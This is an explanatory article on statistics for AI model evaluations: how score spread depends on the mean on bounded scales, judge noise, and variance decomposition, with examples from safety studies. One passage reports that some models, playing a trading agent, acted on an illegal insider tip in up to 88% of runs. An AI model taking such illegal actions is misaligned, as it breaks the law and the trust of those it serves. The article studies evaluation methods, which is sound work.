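# Comparing the variability of AI models' scores after adjusting for the mean, and reporting variance in evaluations

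## What varies when a model is scored repeatedly

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in reply to text they are given. To find out how capable or safe a model is, evaluators give it prepared questions and requests, score its replies and average the scores. Most published results include little more than that average. But a model will often reply differently when given the same request twice, and the two replies may deserve different scores. So the scores have a spread as well as an average, and one model's scores may spread more widely than another's.

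Most scoring scales have a lowest and a highest value, and on such scales the spread of a model's scores tends to change with their average. If one model's scores are more spread out than another's, the reason may just be that their averages differ. Determining whether one model is more variable apart from this effect requires repeated scores and an adjustment for the average.

### Prompts, runs and judges

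A prompt is the text the evaluator sends to the model. A run is a single answer from one model to one prompt, together with its score. Repeating a prompt means sending exactly the same text in a fresh conversation, so that the earlier answer cannot influence the next one.

The score comes from a judge, which may be a person, a program that checks whether code passes its tests, or, very commonly now, another language model with written scoring instructions. Some judges only sort answers into pass and fail, while others use a scale. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge that scores each answer's harmfulness as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or higher as harmful. The lowest and highest scores on a scale are its floor and ceiling.

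### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Most of the variation comes from deliberate random sampling. A language model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, while at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single different draw near the beginning can change the rest of the answer.

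Safety behaviour also varies between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) put 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small models 20 times each, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (a seed is the number that starts the random draws). A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. Mixing temperatures explains some of this variation, but much of it remains at a single temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, the five answers at temperature 1.0 received more than one label on 23.6% of prompts.

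Repeated answers usually differ even at temperature 0, where they should in theory be identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that one model gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other 8.

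The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracting that number can give 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The small difference in the result occasionally changes which token is most probable. When the lab switched to software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched, but generation was markedly slower.

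*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also change answers, especially in models that reason at length before replying, where an early rounding difference can grow into a different chain of thought. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a provider may also replace a model without notice and keep its name, so runs from March and June may come from different models.

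An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by writing and running code, and its score also depends on the environment it runs in. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran the same Claude model on the same coding tasks and changed only the computing resources available to it. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limits than with the tightest limits. They also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, though they did not measure this formally.

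An agent's score varies between runs even when the set-up is held constant. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on the same 500 programming tasks ten times under each of several settings. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setting, and scores still varied at temperature 0.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise in the scores, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the new temperature, because the change alters the behaviour under study. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one of their agents solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. The advice matters even more when comparing spread, because lowering the temperature changes the variability that the evaluator wants to measure.

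Finally, the judge may be inconsistent. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, measures this source of variation separately. Over three complete repeats, the success rate had a standard deviation (a measure of spread, defined below) of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When a judge scored the same stored transcripts three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79, though GPT-5.4 was in a different configuration. Three repeats are too few to trust the exact figures, but the judge's contribution to the variation is clearly not negligible.

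Using one judge for two models is good practice, but the judge can be far noisier on one model's answers than on the other's, so its noise may not cancel out in a comparison. Larsen looked at prompts for which all five of a model's answers at temperature 0 were identical to the last character, so any disagreement in the labels had to come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, and on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

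### How variable the model is, and how uncertain its average is

The mean of a set of scores is their sum divided by their number. The variance is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the mean, divided by the number of scores minus one. The standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the scores. For example, five runs with scores 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3 have a mean of 1. The differences from the mean are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 2, and their squares add up to 6. Dividing 6 by 4 gives a variance of 1.5, and the SD is about 1.2.

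Miller writes the score on a question as s = x + ε, where x is the score that the model would average on that question over endlessly many repeats and ε is a random part that averages zero. Repeating one prompt holds x still and lets ε vary. The variance of those repeated scores is the within-prompt variance. (A whole test also has variation between prompts, because some are harder than others.)

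People often confuse the variability of a model's scores with the uncertainty in their estimated mean. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far from the mean a score might land if a user sends the same prompt tomorrow. The standard error measures how much the average might change if the evaluator collected a new set of runs. For independent runs, it equals the SD divided by the square root of the number of runs.

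*On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives a medical example. Blood sugar in 36 people has a mean of 106 and an SD of 30, so the standard error is 30/6, or 5. Individuals commonly lie 30 or more units from the mean, while the sample mean is probably within about 10 units of the true population value. Measuring more people would shrink the standard error but not the SD, because a larger sample does not make people's blood sugar more alike. Similarly, running a model more times gives a better estimate of the SD of its scores but does not make the scores less variable.

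Confusing the standard deviation with the standard error is an old mistake. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* lists it among the most frequent data-entry errors in reviews of medical studies. Habibzadeh remarks that many authors report the standard error, which is always smaller, to make their data look less variable.

A version of this mistake also occurs in AI evaluations, where it is harder to spot. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) runs models through a 19-question test several times, computes the accuracy of each run, and reports the SD of those accuracies as a measure of consistency. It takes a low SD to indicate stable behaviour and a high one to suggest fragility. But each accuracy is already an average over 19 questions, so its SD behaves like a standard error. On a test with ten times as many questions of the same kind, the SD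 would fall to roughly a third, even though the model would be just as erratic on any single question. The differences of 2.2 to 6.0 points in Bjarnason and colleagues are also between averages, in this case over 500 tasks. They are useful for judging how far to trust a leaderboard, but they are a poor measure of how much an agent varies on a given task.

### Two models and one prompt

Two fictional models, A and B, each answer the same prompt 200 times. The same judge scores every answer for harm from 0 (none) to 10.

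| Model | Runs | Mean harm score | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 200 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

On this prompt, B is almost certainly the more harmful model on average, because the means differ by 2.0 and the standard errors are only about 0.08 for A and 0.14 for B. The SD of B's scores is also two-thirds larger than A's. Anyone who reads a larger SD as fragility would therefore also call B the more erratic model.

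B's scores may spread more widely than A's only because A's mean is close to the lowest possible score, which leaves its scores almost no room to fall below the mean. A's scores might spread just as widely if their mean were 3.0, or B might still vary more than A even if the two had the same mean. We can't tell which from the table alone.

Real data give some support to each reading. Within each of Larsen's four models, the prompts that drew more compliance also drew less stable labels, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70 (−1 would mean that the two orderings were exact opposites). These models refuse most of the time, so their labels became less stable as their behaviour moved away from that extreme, which fits the idea that spread follows the average. The pattern does not hold across the models. Gemma 3 12B refused least often, in 78.5% of answers, and was the most stable of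 the four, while Qwen3 8B refused 92.5% of the time and was less stable. Four models are a small sample, but they show that the average need not determine how stable a model is.

Someone deciding whether to deploy B may only need to know how often it will produce an answer that scores 8 or more. They can estimate that by counting such answers, without knowing why they occur. The reason starts to matter when the developer proposes a fix. Suppose further training lowers B's mean to 1.0. If B's extra spread came only with its higher mean, the spread should shrink too, and B would look much like A. If B is more variable in its own right, it may still produce occasional bad answers despite its low average, and a test with one or two runs per prompt will tend to miss them.

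Large numbers of users can encounter harmful answers that small tests miss. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. With one answer per request at temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1.0, at least one harmful answer appeared for 74.0% of the requests to Llama and 63.9% of those to Qwen. These figures depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would show a "harmful" answer even if the model never gave one. The figure for Olmo-3-7B was 17.9%, so the judge can hardly have been that inaccurate, at least on Olmo's answers. If a model answers a million such requests a day, a harmful answer that occurs once in 10,000 answers will occur about 100 times a day.

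Inconsistency is harmful even when no single answer does much damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an agent that approves a request on one attempt and denies it on the next, which reduces users' trust.

To find out whether one model's scores vary more than another's after adjusting for the mean, an evaluator first runs both models many times under the same settings and tests whether their raw standard deviations differ by more than chance would explain. The evaluator then adjusts for the mean, either by dividing each model's spread by a quantity that depends on its mean or by fitting a single statistical model that describes the mean and the spread together. The remaining difference in spread is the adjusted difference. It needs its own margin of uncertainty and a check that other reasonable adjustments give the same result. Pass/fail scores need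 separate treatment because, for repeated independent runs of one prompt, the pass rate alone determines the variance, so no difference in spread can remain after the adjustment. The evaluator then reports each model's average and spread, along with both the raw and the adjusted comparisons.

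## Why the mean and the spread move together

On a scale with a lowest and a highest score, the mean limits how far the scores can spread. If a model's harm scores average 0 on a scale from 0 to 10, they must all be 0, because there are no negative scores to balance positive ones. A mean of 1 allows some variation, and a mean of 5 allows the most.

### The largest possible variance

Write L for the floor of the scale, U for the ceiling and x for any score. Neither x − L nor U − x can be negative, so their product cannot be negative, and neither can the average of that product over all the scores. The product expands to (L + U)x − LU − x². The average of x is the mean, and the average of x² is the variance plus the square of the mean. The average of the whole expression is therefore (mean − L)(U − mean) − variance. Since this is at least zero,

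variance ≤ (mean − L)(U − mean).

This is the Bhatia–Davis inequality, from *A better bound on the variance* (Bhatia and Davis, 2000). The variance reaches the limit only if every score is at the floor or the ceiling. On a scale from 0 to 10, the limits are as follows.

| Mean | Largest variance | Largest SD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 × 10 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3 × 7 = 21 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 5.0 |
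| 9 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 3.0 |

A model with a mean of 1 can reach an SD of 3.0 only by scoring 0 in nine runs out of ten and 10 in the other. The ceiling limits the SD of a model that averages 9 as much as the floor limits the SD of one that averages 1.

These limits assume many runs. In a mathematical supplement to *Sidelining the Mean*, Mestdagh (2017) works out the exact maximum variance for small samples. If two scores both lie strictly between the floor and the ceiling, moving them apart by equal amounts keeps the mean the same and raises the variance. Repeating this step leaves at most one score between the floor and the ceiling. For example, five runs with a mean of 1 add up to 5, so none of them can score 10. The most spread-out set is 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, with a variance of 5, well below the 9 in the table.

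Of the two invented models in the first section, A has a mean of 1.0, so its SD could be at most 3.0, and B has a mean of 3.0, so its SD could be at most 4.6. Their actual SDs, 1.2 and 2.0, are less than half of these maximums. A could have had B's SD of 2.0 with the same mean, so the floor did not force A's spread to be smaller.

The mean still affects the spread when scores are well inside the limit. *Sidelining the Mean*, by Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues, is about people who repeatedly rate their mood on a scale such as 0 to 100, and it covers several common distributions of such scores. One is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between two ends. Its variance is the largest possible variance divided by 1 + v, where v measures how tightly the scores cluster around their mean. If v stays the same, the spread changes in proportion to the limit. With v = 5 on a 0–10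 scale, the SD is 1.2 at a mean of 1 and 1.9 at a mean of 3. Two models with the same v could therefore show most of the gap between A and B.

Clinicians regard highly variable negative emotions as a core feature of borderline personality disorder. Mestdagh and colleagues reanalysed data on patients with the disorder and found that their greater variability may come entirely from their higher average level of negative emotion.

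The ends of a scale can also hide variation. Once an answer is harmless enough to score 0, an even more harmless answer scores 0 too. Statisticians call this a floor effect, or a ceiling effect when it happens at the top of the scale. Broad labels hide variation in a similar way. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models in Larsen's refusal study, produced identical text in all five runs at temperature 0 on only 17.6% of prompts, yet its label changed on only 9.2%. Much of the hidden variation was probably inconsequential rewording, but an evaluator can't tell from the labels alone.

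### Pass/fail scores

A pass/fail score can only be 0 or 1, so every score lies at the floor or the ceiling and the variance always equals its limit. If the pass rate is p, the mean is also p and the variance is exactly p(1 − p). (The usual formula for a sample, which divides by the number of runs minus one, gives a slightly larger figure, but p and the number of runs still determine it completely.)

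Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 10% of runs. The variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the SD is 0.30. If further training cuts the rate to 1%, the SD falls to 0.10. A developer who then said the model had become both safer and more consistent would be reporting the same improvement twice, because the lower SD follows from the lower rate. Pass rates can still differ from prompt to prompt, though, and this matters a good deal for refusals.

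Combining several pass/fail checks gives a finer score, but its variance still depends on its mean. If the score is the share of n independent checks that an answer passes, and each check has the same pass probability p, the score has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. More checks reduce the spread at every mean between 0 and 1, but the spread is still largest when the mean is one half.

### Costs and counts

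Costs, token use and numbers of errors have a floor of zero but no ceiling, so their mean limits their spread only very loosely. Mestdagh shows that the SD of N values of this kind can be as large as the mean times the square root of N, which happens when one run accounts for the entire total. Even so, the spread usually rises with the mean. For example, a count of independent rare events has a variance about equal to its mean, so a model that averages 4 errors per task would have an SD of about 2, and one that averages 16 would have an SD of about 4.

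The spread of costs can rise even more steeply with the mean. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) made 2,700 runs of one model, Kimi K3, on five programming tasks, using 12 versions of the instructions, three levels of reasoning effort and 15 repeats of each combination. The cost of repeats typically varied by a factor of about 1.34, and changing the instructions had no measurable effect on that factor. In dollars, the spread grew almost in proportion to the average cost, so expensive settings were hardly more variable in percentage terms. On logarithmic axes, the slope was 1.08, where 1 would mean exact proportion, and the correlation was 0.95.

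The choice between dollars and percentages can change the conclusion. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 programming problems. Token use varied most on the problems where it was highest, which they took as a sign that agents become increasingly unstable on complex tasks. But proportional growth like Smékal's would produce the same pattern even if stability didn't change. The paper's SD for each problem also pools all eight models, which differ more from one another on hard problems. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on problems that no model solved than on problems that every model solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more.

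### Judges who avoid the ends of the scale

A judge can narrow a scale by rarely using its ends. Suppose a judge with a 0–10 scale never scores below 2 or above 8. At a mean of 3, the largest possible variance is (3 − 2)(8 − 3) = 5, compared with 21 for the full scale.

Language models often judge in roughly this way. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring, cites several earlier studies in which language models avoided extreme ratings. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared language-model judges with human markers on essays scored from 0 to 1000. The judges' scores averaged 62 points above the human scores for the 20% of essays that the humans rated lowest, and 216 points below for the 20% they rated highest.

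Part of this apparent compression comes from noise in the human ratings. An essay can land in the bottom fifth because its markers happened to be harsh, and even a perfect judge would then tend to score it higher. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), when one person's rating of an essay was a level higher, a second person's rating was on average only 0.44 to 0.54 of a level higher, depending on the trait. The corresponding figures for the judges ran from 0.14 to 0.54. The judges do compress the scale, since noise alone would have given them higher figures than the second person. The study compared them with the combined rating of two people, which is less noisy than one person's.

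However, judges don't always avoid the bottom of the scale. In the same study, the combined human rating was at the lowest level for 1 of 1,548 essay-trait combinations, while five judges each gave that level between 30 and 376 times. An evaluator has to look at the scores a judge gives to know where its floor and ceiling are.

### A tie that comes from behaviour

The mean and the spread can also move together because of how the model behaves. Suppose a model always refuses plainly dangerous requests, but answers borderline requests in some runs and refuses them in others. Borderline requests will then have a higher average harm score and a larger spread, both because they are ambiguous. Mestdagh and colleagues warn that the same can happen in people. Correcting for the ends of the scale removes only the dependence the scale creates, so a person's average and variability may still both depend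 on some other trait.

With graded scores these two explanations can come apart. Borderline requests might produce scores that cluster less tightly than the mean alone would lead one to expect. With pass/fail scores they can't, because a pass rate near one half and a model that wavers between two outcomes are the same fact. (Whether an evaluator should remove the behavioural part as well is a separate question, which depends on what the comparison is for.)

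### Refusals that change from run to run

Larsen's study shows how easily an effect of how a score is calculated can be mistaken for a finding about behaviour. A judge labelled each of a model's 20 answers to a prompt as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of those answers that received the most common label. A prompt with 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 compliant ones scores 9/20, or 0.45, and a prompt with 20 identical labels scores 1. Larsen also reports a flip rate, the percentage of prompts that received more than one label.

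Within each model, prompts with more compliance had a lower index (rank correlations of −0.47 to −0.70, as mentioned in the first section). Larsen concludes that models waver more on borderline requests. That may well be true, but the index would tend to produce such a correlation in any model that usually refuses.

With two labels, refusal and compliance, and a compliance rate of p, the index is the larger of p and 1 − p. It therefore falls from 1 to 0.5 as p rises from 0 to 0.5, then rises again. If every prompt had a compliance rate below 0.5, the rank correlation between compliance rate and the index would be exactly −1, regardless of why the model complied.

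A third label loosens this relationship without removing it.

| Compliance rate | Index with two labels | Possible index with three labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 to 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.35 to 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When the compliance rate is below one half, the index cannot exceed 1 minus that rate, so its upper limit still falls as compliance rises. But a prompt with no compliance can have an index as low as 0.5 if its answers are split between refusal and partial compliance. Such splits were common. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate dropped from 24.9% to 11.4%, so more than half of the prompts with mixed labels had only refusals and partial answers. These prompts weaken the correlation, as do prompts with compliance rates above one half. For models that mostly refuse, a negative correlation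 was still close to inevitable, so it is poor evidence that borderline requests have an effect of their own.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that earlier studies found only a weak correlation between correctness and consistency, but this doesn't show that the two are nearly independent. If pass rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two-label index would fall over the first half of that range and rise over the second. Its correlation with the pass rate would then be zero, even though the pass rate determined it exactly.

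Larsen's breakdown by topic is better evidence of wavering. Of the 112 prompts that a keyword search classed as copyright requests, 89.3% had an index below 0.8, which Larsen counts as unstable. Their average index was 0.568 and their average compliance rate was 45.9%. The answers to individual prompts were mixed, whereas a model that always complied with 46% of the prompts and always refused the rest would have about the same compliance rate but an index of 1 on every prompt. None of the 15 self-harm prompts was unstable, and their average index was 0.990. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm and much less on copyright. Keyword sorting is crude, and pooling four temperatures adds some instability, but the difference between the topics is very large.

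### Why Qwen3 refuses more and is less stable

As the first section mentioned, the model that refused most often was not the most stable. Larsen's full comparison, which used Claude 3.5 Haiku to judge all four models, gives more detail.

| Model | Refusals | Mean index | Flip rate | Prompts with index below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 0.965 | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.2% | 0.944 | 27.3% | 10.4% |
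| Qwen3 8B | 92.5% | 0.938 | 27.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 0.938 | 26.3% | 12.0% |

The gap between Gemma and Qwen3 is larger than the choice of prompts would explain, since the 95% confidence intervals for their mean indices do not overlap (0.958 to 0.971 for Gemma, 0.929 to 0.946 for Qwen3). Mixing temperatures doesn't explain the gap either, because Gemma had the lower flip rate at each of the four temperatures. At temperature 0, the rates were 4.9% for Gemma and 12.0% for Qwen3, and at temperature 1.0 they were 12.6% and 18.4%.

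A prompt's index can't be smaller than the share of its answers that are refusals, so a model's mean index can't be smaller than its refusal rate. Given the figures in the table, Qwen3's mean index had to be between 0.925 and 1, and at 0.938 it is near the bottom of that range. Gemma's had to be between 0.785 and 1, and at 0.965 it is near the top.

Suppose two models are each tested repeatedly on 100 prompts. The first refuses 80 of them every time and complies with the other 20 every time, so its refusal rate is 80% and its mean index is 1. The second refuses 85 every time and the other 15 in half of its runs. Its refusal rate is higher, at 92.5%, but its mean index is lower, at 0.925.

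Gemma resembles the first of these models. Although 21.5% of its answers were not refusals, only 3.5% differed from the most common label for their prompt. So at least 18 of those 21.5 percentage points came from prompts where its most common label was partial or full compliance. Qwen3 gave the same non-refusing label in all 20 runs on at most about 1.3% of prompts, so nearly all of its non-refusals came from prompts where its label varied between runs.

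The average refusal rate does not explain why Qwen3 is less stable. From the average alone, we would expect it to be more stable. The refusal rates on individual prompts may still explain most of the gap, because the limit on the spread applies to each prompt separately. An evaluator who compares the two models "at the same level" therefore has to match their refusal rates on each prompt, not just their overall averages.

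### More harmful and more variable after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two ordinary question-and-answer datasets with anything related to safety left out. They then sent each model the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench test and measured the share it fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this harmfulness score substantially in every case.

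They ran the whole test five times on the same model at temperature 0.7 to see how repeatable the score was. The five scores generally covered a wider range for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. A higher fulfilment rate could widen the range by itself, so this doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning makes models more erratic as well as more harmful. If a model fulfilled every request with the same probability, raising that probability from 10% to 50% would increase the SD of the test score from 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points. Real requests differ, and the SD depends on how many of them have intermediate fulfilment rates, as the comparison of Gemma and Qwen3 showed. That number can't be determined from the lowest and highest of five overall scores, and a range based on five values is only a rough measure of spread.

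Fraser and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning five times with different random seeds. In one setting, Llama fine-tuned for four passes through the data scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. At that level, random variation in the answers gives the test score an SD of at most about 2 points, so a gap of 9 points among five models would be unusual. The seeds probably produced models with different average harmfulness, although this was the widest gap among many settings. Such differences between models are a serious problem for anyone who compares fine-tuning methods on a single training run, but they are little evidence of how much any one model varies.

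GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, scored lower on harmfulness after fine-tuning, probably because OpenAI applies its own safety measures. Its scores still varied widely between seeds, so separately trained versions can disagree even when the average does not rise.

The most promising data in the study are graded toxicity scores. When a model fulfilled a hate-speech request, Fraser and colleagues had Google's Perspective API rate the toxicity of the answer from 0 to 1. After Mistral was fine-tuned on one of the two collections, the mean, maximum and variance of its scores all increased. On this scale the largest possible variance is 0.09 at a mean of 0.1 and 0.21 at a mean of 0.3, so one would expect a higher mean to come with a larger variance. The scores also come from many different requests, and the set of requests changes as the model begins to fulfil some it used to refuse. To find out whether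 fine-tuning made the answers themselves more variable, an evaluator would need to repeat the same requests many times before and after, and calculate a mean and an SD for each request.

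## Collecting repeated scores and testing the raw difference

To compare how much two models' scores vary, an evaluator must first decide what to change between one score and the next. Each choice gives a different variance, which can be used to answer a different question.

| Question | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Will a user who sends the same prompt again get an equally good answer? | The run | Prompt, model, judge |
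| Does the model do much worse on some tasks than on others? | The prompt | Model, judge |
| Does the phrasing of a request matter? | The wording of one task | Task, model, judge |
| Would the judge give the same answer the same score again? | The judgement, or the judge's instructions | Answer |
| Would another model trained the same way behave alike? | The training seed | Training data and method, prompts, judge |

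The invented models A and B each answered one prompt 200 times, so their SDs describe variation between runs. The SDs don't measure how scores change when the prompt is reworded, and they apply only to these two trained models. Fraser and colleagues' results suggest that a different training seed can produce a model with a different average, so anyone comparing two training methods needs several trained models per method, however often they run each one.

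### Variation within prompts and between them

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the law of total variance to divide the variance of a model's scores on a test into two parts:

total variance = variance of the prompts' true averages + average within-prompt variance.

A prompt's true average is the model's mean score on it over infinitely many runs. Wang remarks that the second part is usually impossible to measure directly outside computing, because people can't completely forget their earlier thoughts and nobody can undo a medical treatment and try it again. By contrast, an evaluator can rerun a language model from scratch as many times as they like.

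The law applies to rewordings of one task as well as to different tasks. In one set of experiments, seven models played a trading agent that could save its company by acting on an illegal tip. The researchers wrote 36 variants that kept the dilemma but changed details such as names, punctuation and phrasing, and ran each variant 300 times at temperature 0.7. The GPT and Claude models never acted on the tip. For three of the others, surface changes alone moved the rate of illegal trading from 0% to between 70% and 88%. Llama-3.3-70B traded illegally in 77.3% of runs when the company was named WhiteStone Inc, 53.0% when it was Granite Capital, 43.0% when it was Meridian Partners and 88.3% when it was Phoenix Asset Management.

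An illegal trade scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The four rates average 65.4%, and their variance is 0.033 (dividing by four, since these four names are the whole set). The variance within each name is p(1 − p), where p is that name's rate, and it averages 0.193. The two parts add up to 0.226, which matches the variance of all the scores pooled, 0.654 × 0.346.

The company's name therefore accounts for only 15% of the variance, even though changing it moved the rate by 45 percentage points. Single pass/fail answers vary so much at intermediate rates that even a very large shift in the average accounts for only a small share of the variance, so a small share is not evidence that a factor is harmless.

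Averages from a limited number of runs also differ by chance. This increases the variance between them by the within-prompt variance divided by the number of runs. The increase is less than 0.001 with 300 runs per name, but it would be 0.039 with five runs, which is more than the whole effect of the name. An evaluator with few runs per prompt should subtract this amount before reporting a between-prompt variance.

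### A crossed design

In a crossed design, every model answers every prompt and every judge scores every answer. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, writes each score in such a design as a sum:

score = overall average + model + prompt + judge + model × prompt + model × judge + prompt × judge + model × prompt × judge + repeat.

The terms with a × are interactions. Model × judge, for example, is large if one judge favours a particular model, and model × prompt is large if a model does unusually well on certain prompts. The repeat term is the variation between repeated scores when everything else is held fixed.

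Anand collected three repeats of every combination because, with only one, the last two terms are impossible to tell apart. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven language models score 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 measures. On average, 34.4% of the variance lay between transcripts and 33.4% between the scoring models. The other 32.2% was specific to a model and a transcript. With one score per combination, that last share could be a lasting disagreement about the transcript, or it could be a model that would score the same transcript differently next time. (The models ran at temperature 0, which makes the first more likely but doesn't guarantee it.)

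Repeated scores can't be used to measure variance if the software returns a stored copy of an earlier response. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeated judgements were byte-for-byte identical and the repeat variance came out as zero, because the service that passed requests to the judges was caching their responses. Anand noticed only because the logs recorded an identifier for each response.

For a comparison of two models' spread, a smaller design is enough:

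1. Choose the prompts in advance, say 50, and send each one to both models five times in fresh conversations with the same settings.
2. Mix the order, so that both models' runs fall in the same hours and days.
3. Hide the models' names from the judge and have it score every answer once.
4. Pick 100 answers from each model at random and have the judge score each of them three more times, with caching off.
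5. Have the judge score the same answers again under two or three rewordings of its instructions.

The judge's variance is the variance among repeated scores of the same answer, averaged over answers. The within-prompt variance of the scores from step 3 includes both the model's variance and the judge's, so subtracting the judge's variance leaves the model's. The evaluator should do this separately for each model because the judge's variance can differ between models. For example, Larsen's judge gave mixed labels to identical answers far more often for Qwen 2.5 than for Llama.

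### How much comes from the judge

The judge's share of the variance can be very small. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b review real patients' records for medication problems in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*. A language-model judge scored each review from 0 to 1 against a clinician's assessment. Over ten runs on the same patient, the scores had an average SD of 0.192 (190 patients), and the highest and lowest were on average 0.55 apart. The judge's own SD averaged 0.041 (200 patients). Squaring these SDs gives variances of about 0.037 and 0.0017, so the judge contributed roughly 5% of the variance. Removing the judge's variance would lower the system's SD only from 0.192 to 0.188.

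Other judges are much noisier. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports 50 repeated judgements of the same answers to 29 questions, and its reliability figures imply that repeat noise made up about 42% of the variance in scores from GPT-4o-mini and 23% for GPT-4.1-mini. These shares depend on the answers as well as the judge, because the same amount of noise would have been a smaller share if the answers had differed more in quality.

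A judge may be unreliable even if it gives the same scores every time. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot with 20 responses in which the judge's scores were identical across two administrations, giving a reliability of 1.000. A judge that ignored the responses and always gave the same score would have the same reliability. In a simulation of a judge whose scores don't change on repetition, varying the instructions gave a usable reliability estimate, though it was imprecise with three phrasings.

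A judge's instructions can change scores substantially. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge the same set of answers from six models to 400 harmful requests. Depending on the version, it judged between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful. Changes in surface phrasing alone moved the rate by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points across all 12 versions. Each model answered each request once, so none of this variation came from repeated runs.

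The judge's instructions also change the spread, because the spread of pass/fail scores depends on their mean. The SD of DeepSeek's pooled scores is 0.34 at a harmful rate of 13.3% and 0.48 at 37.5%. If someone took A's scores from one report and B's from another, and the judges were given different instructions, they could find a difference in spread between two identical models.

Zhang's rates moved most on copyright requests, by 39.6 points, and Larsen also found the least stable labels there. Some of that instability may have come from the judge being inconsistent about what counts as a violation, rather than from changes in the models' responses.

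### How much comes from prompts and runs

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to list uses for a plastic bottle. They phrased the request in ten ways and ran each phrasing 100 times per model. An automated scorer rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and an answer's score was the average over its ideas. They also counted the ideas in each answer.

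| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model × prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The same answers thus gave very different shares depending on what the researchers measured. The prompt share also depends on the design. All ten prompts made the same request. Some differed only by a typing error or a change of order, while others told the model it was the most creative person on the planet. A test with ten unrelated tasks would have a different between-prompt variance.

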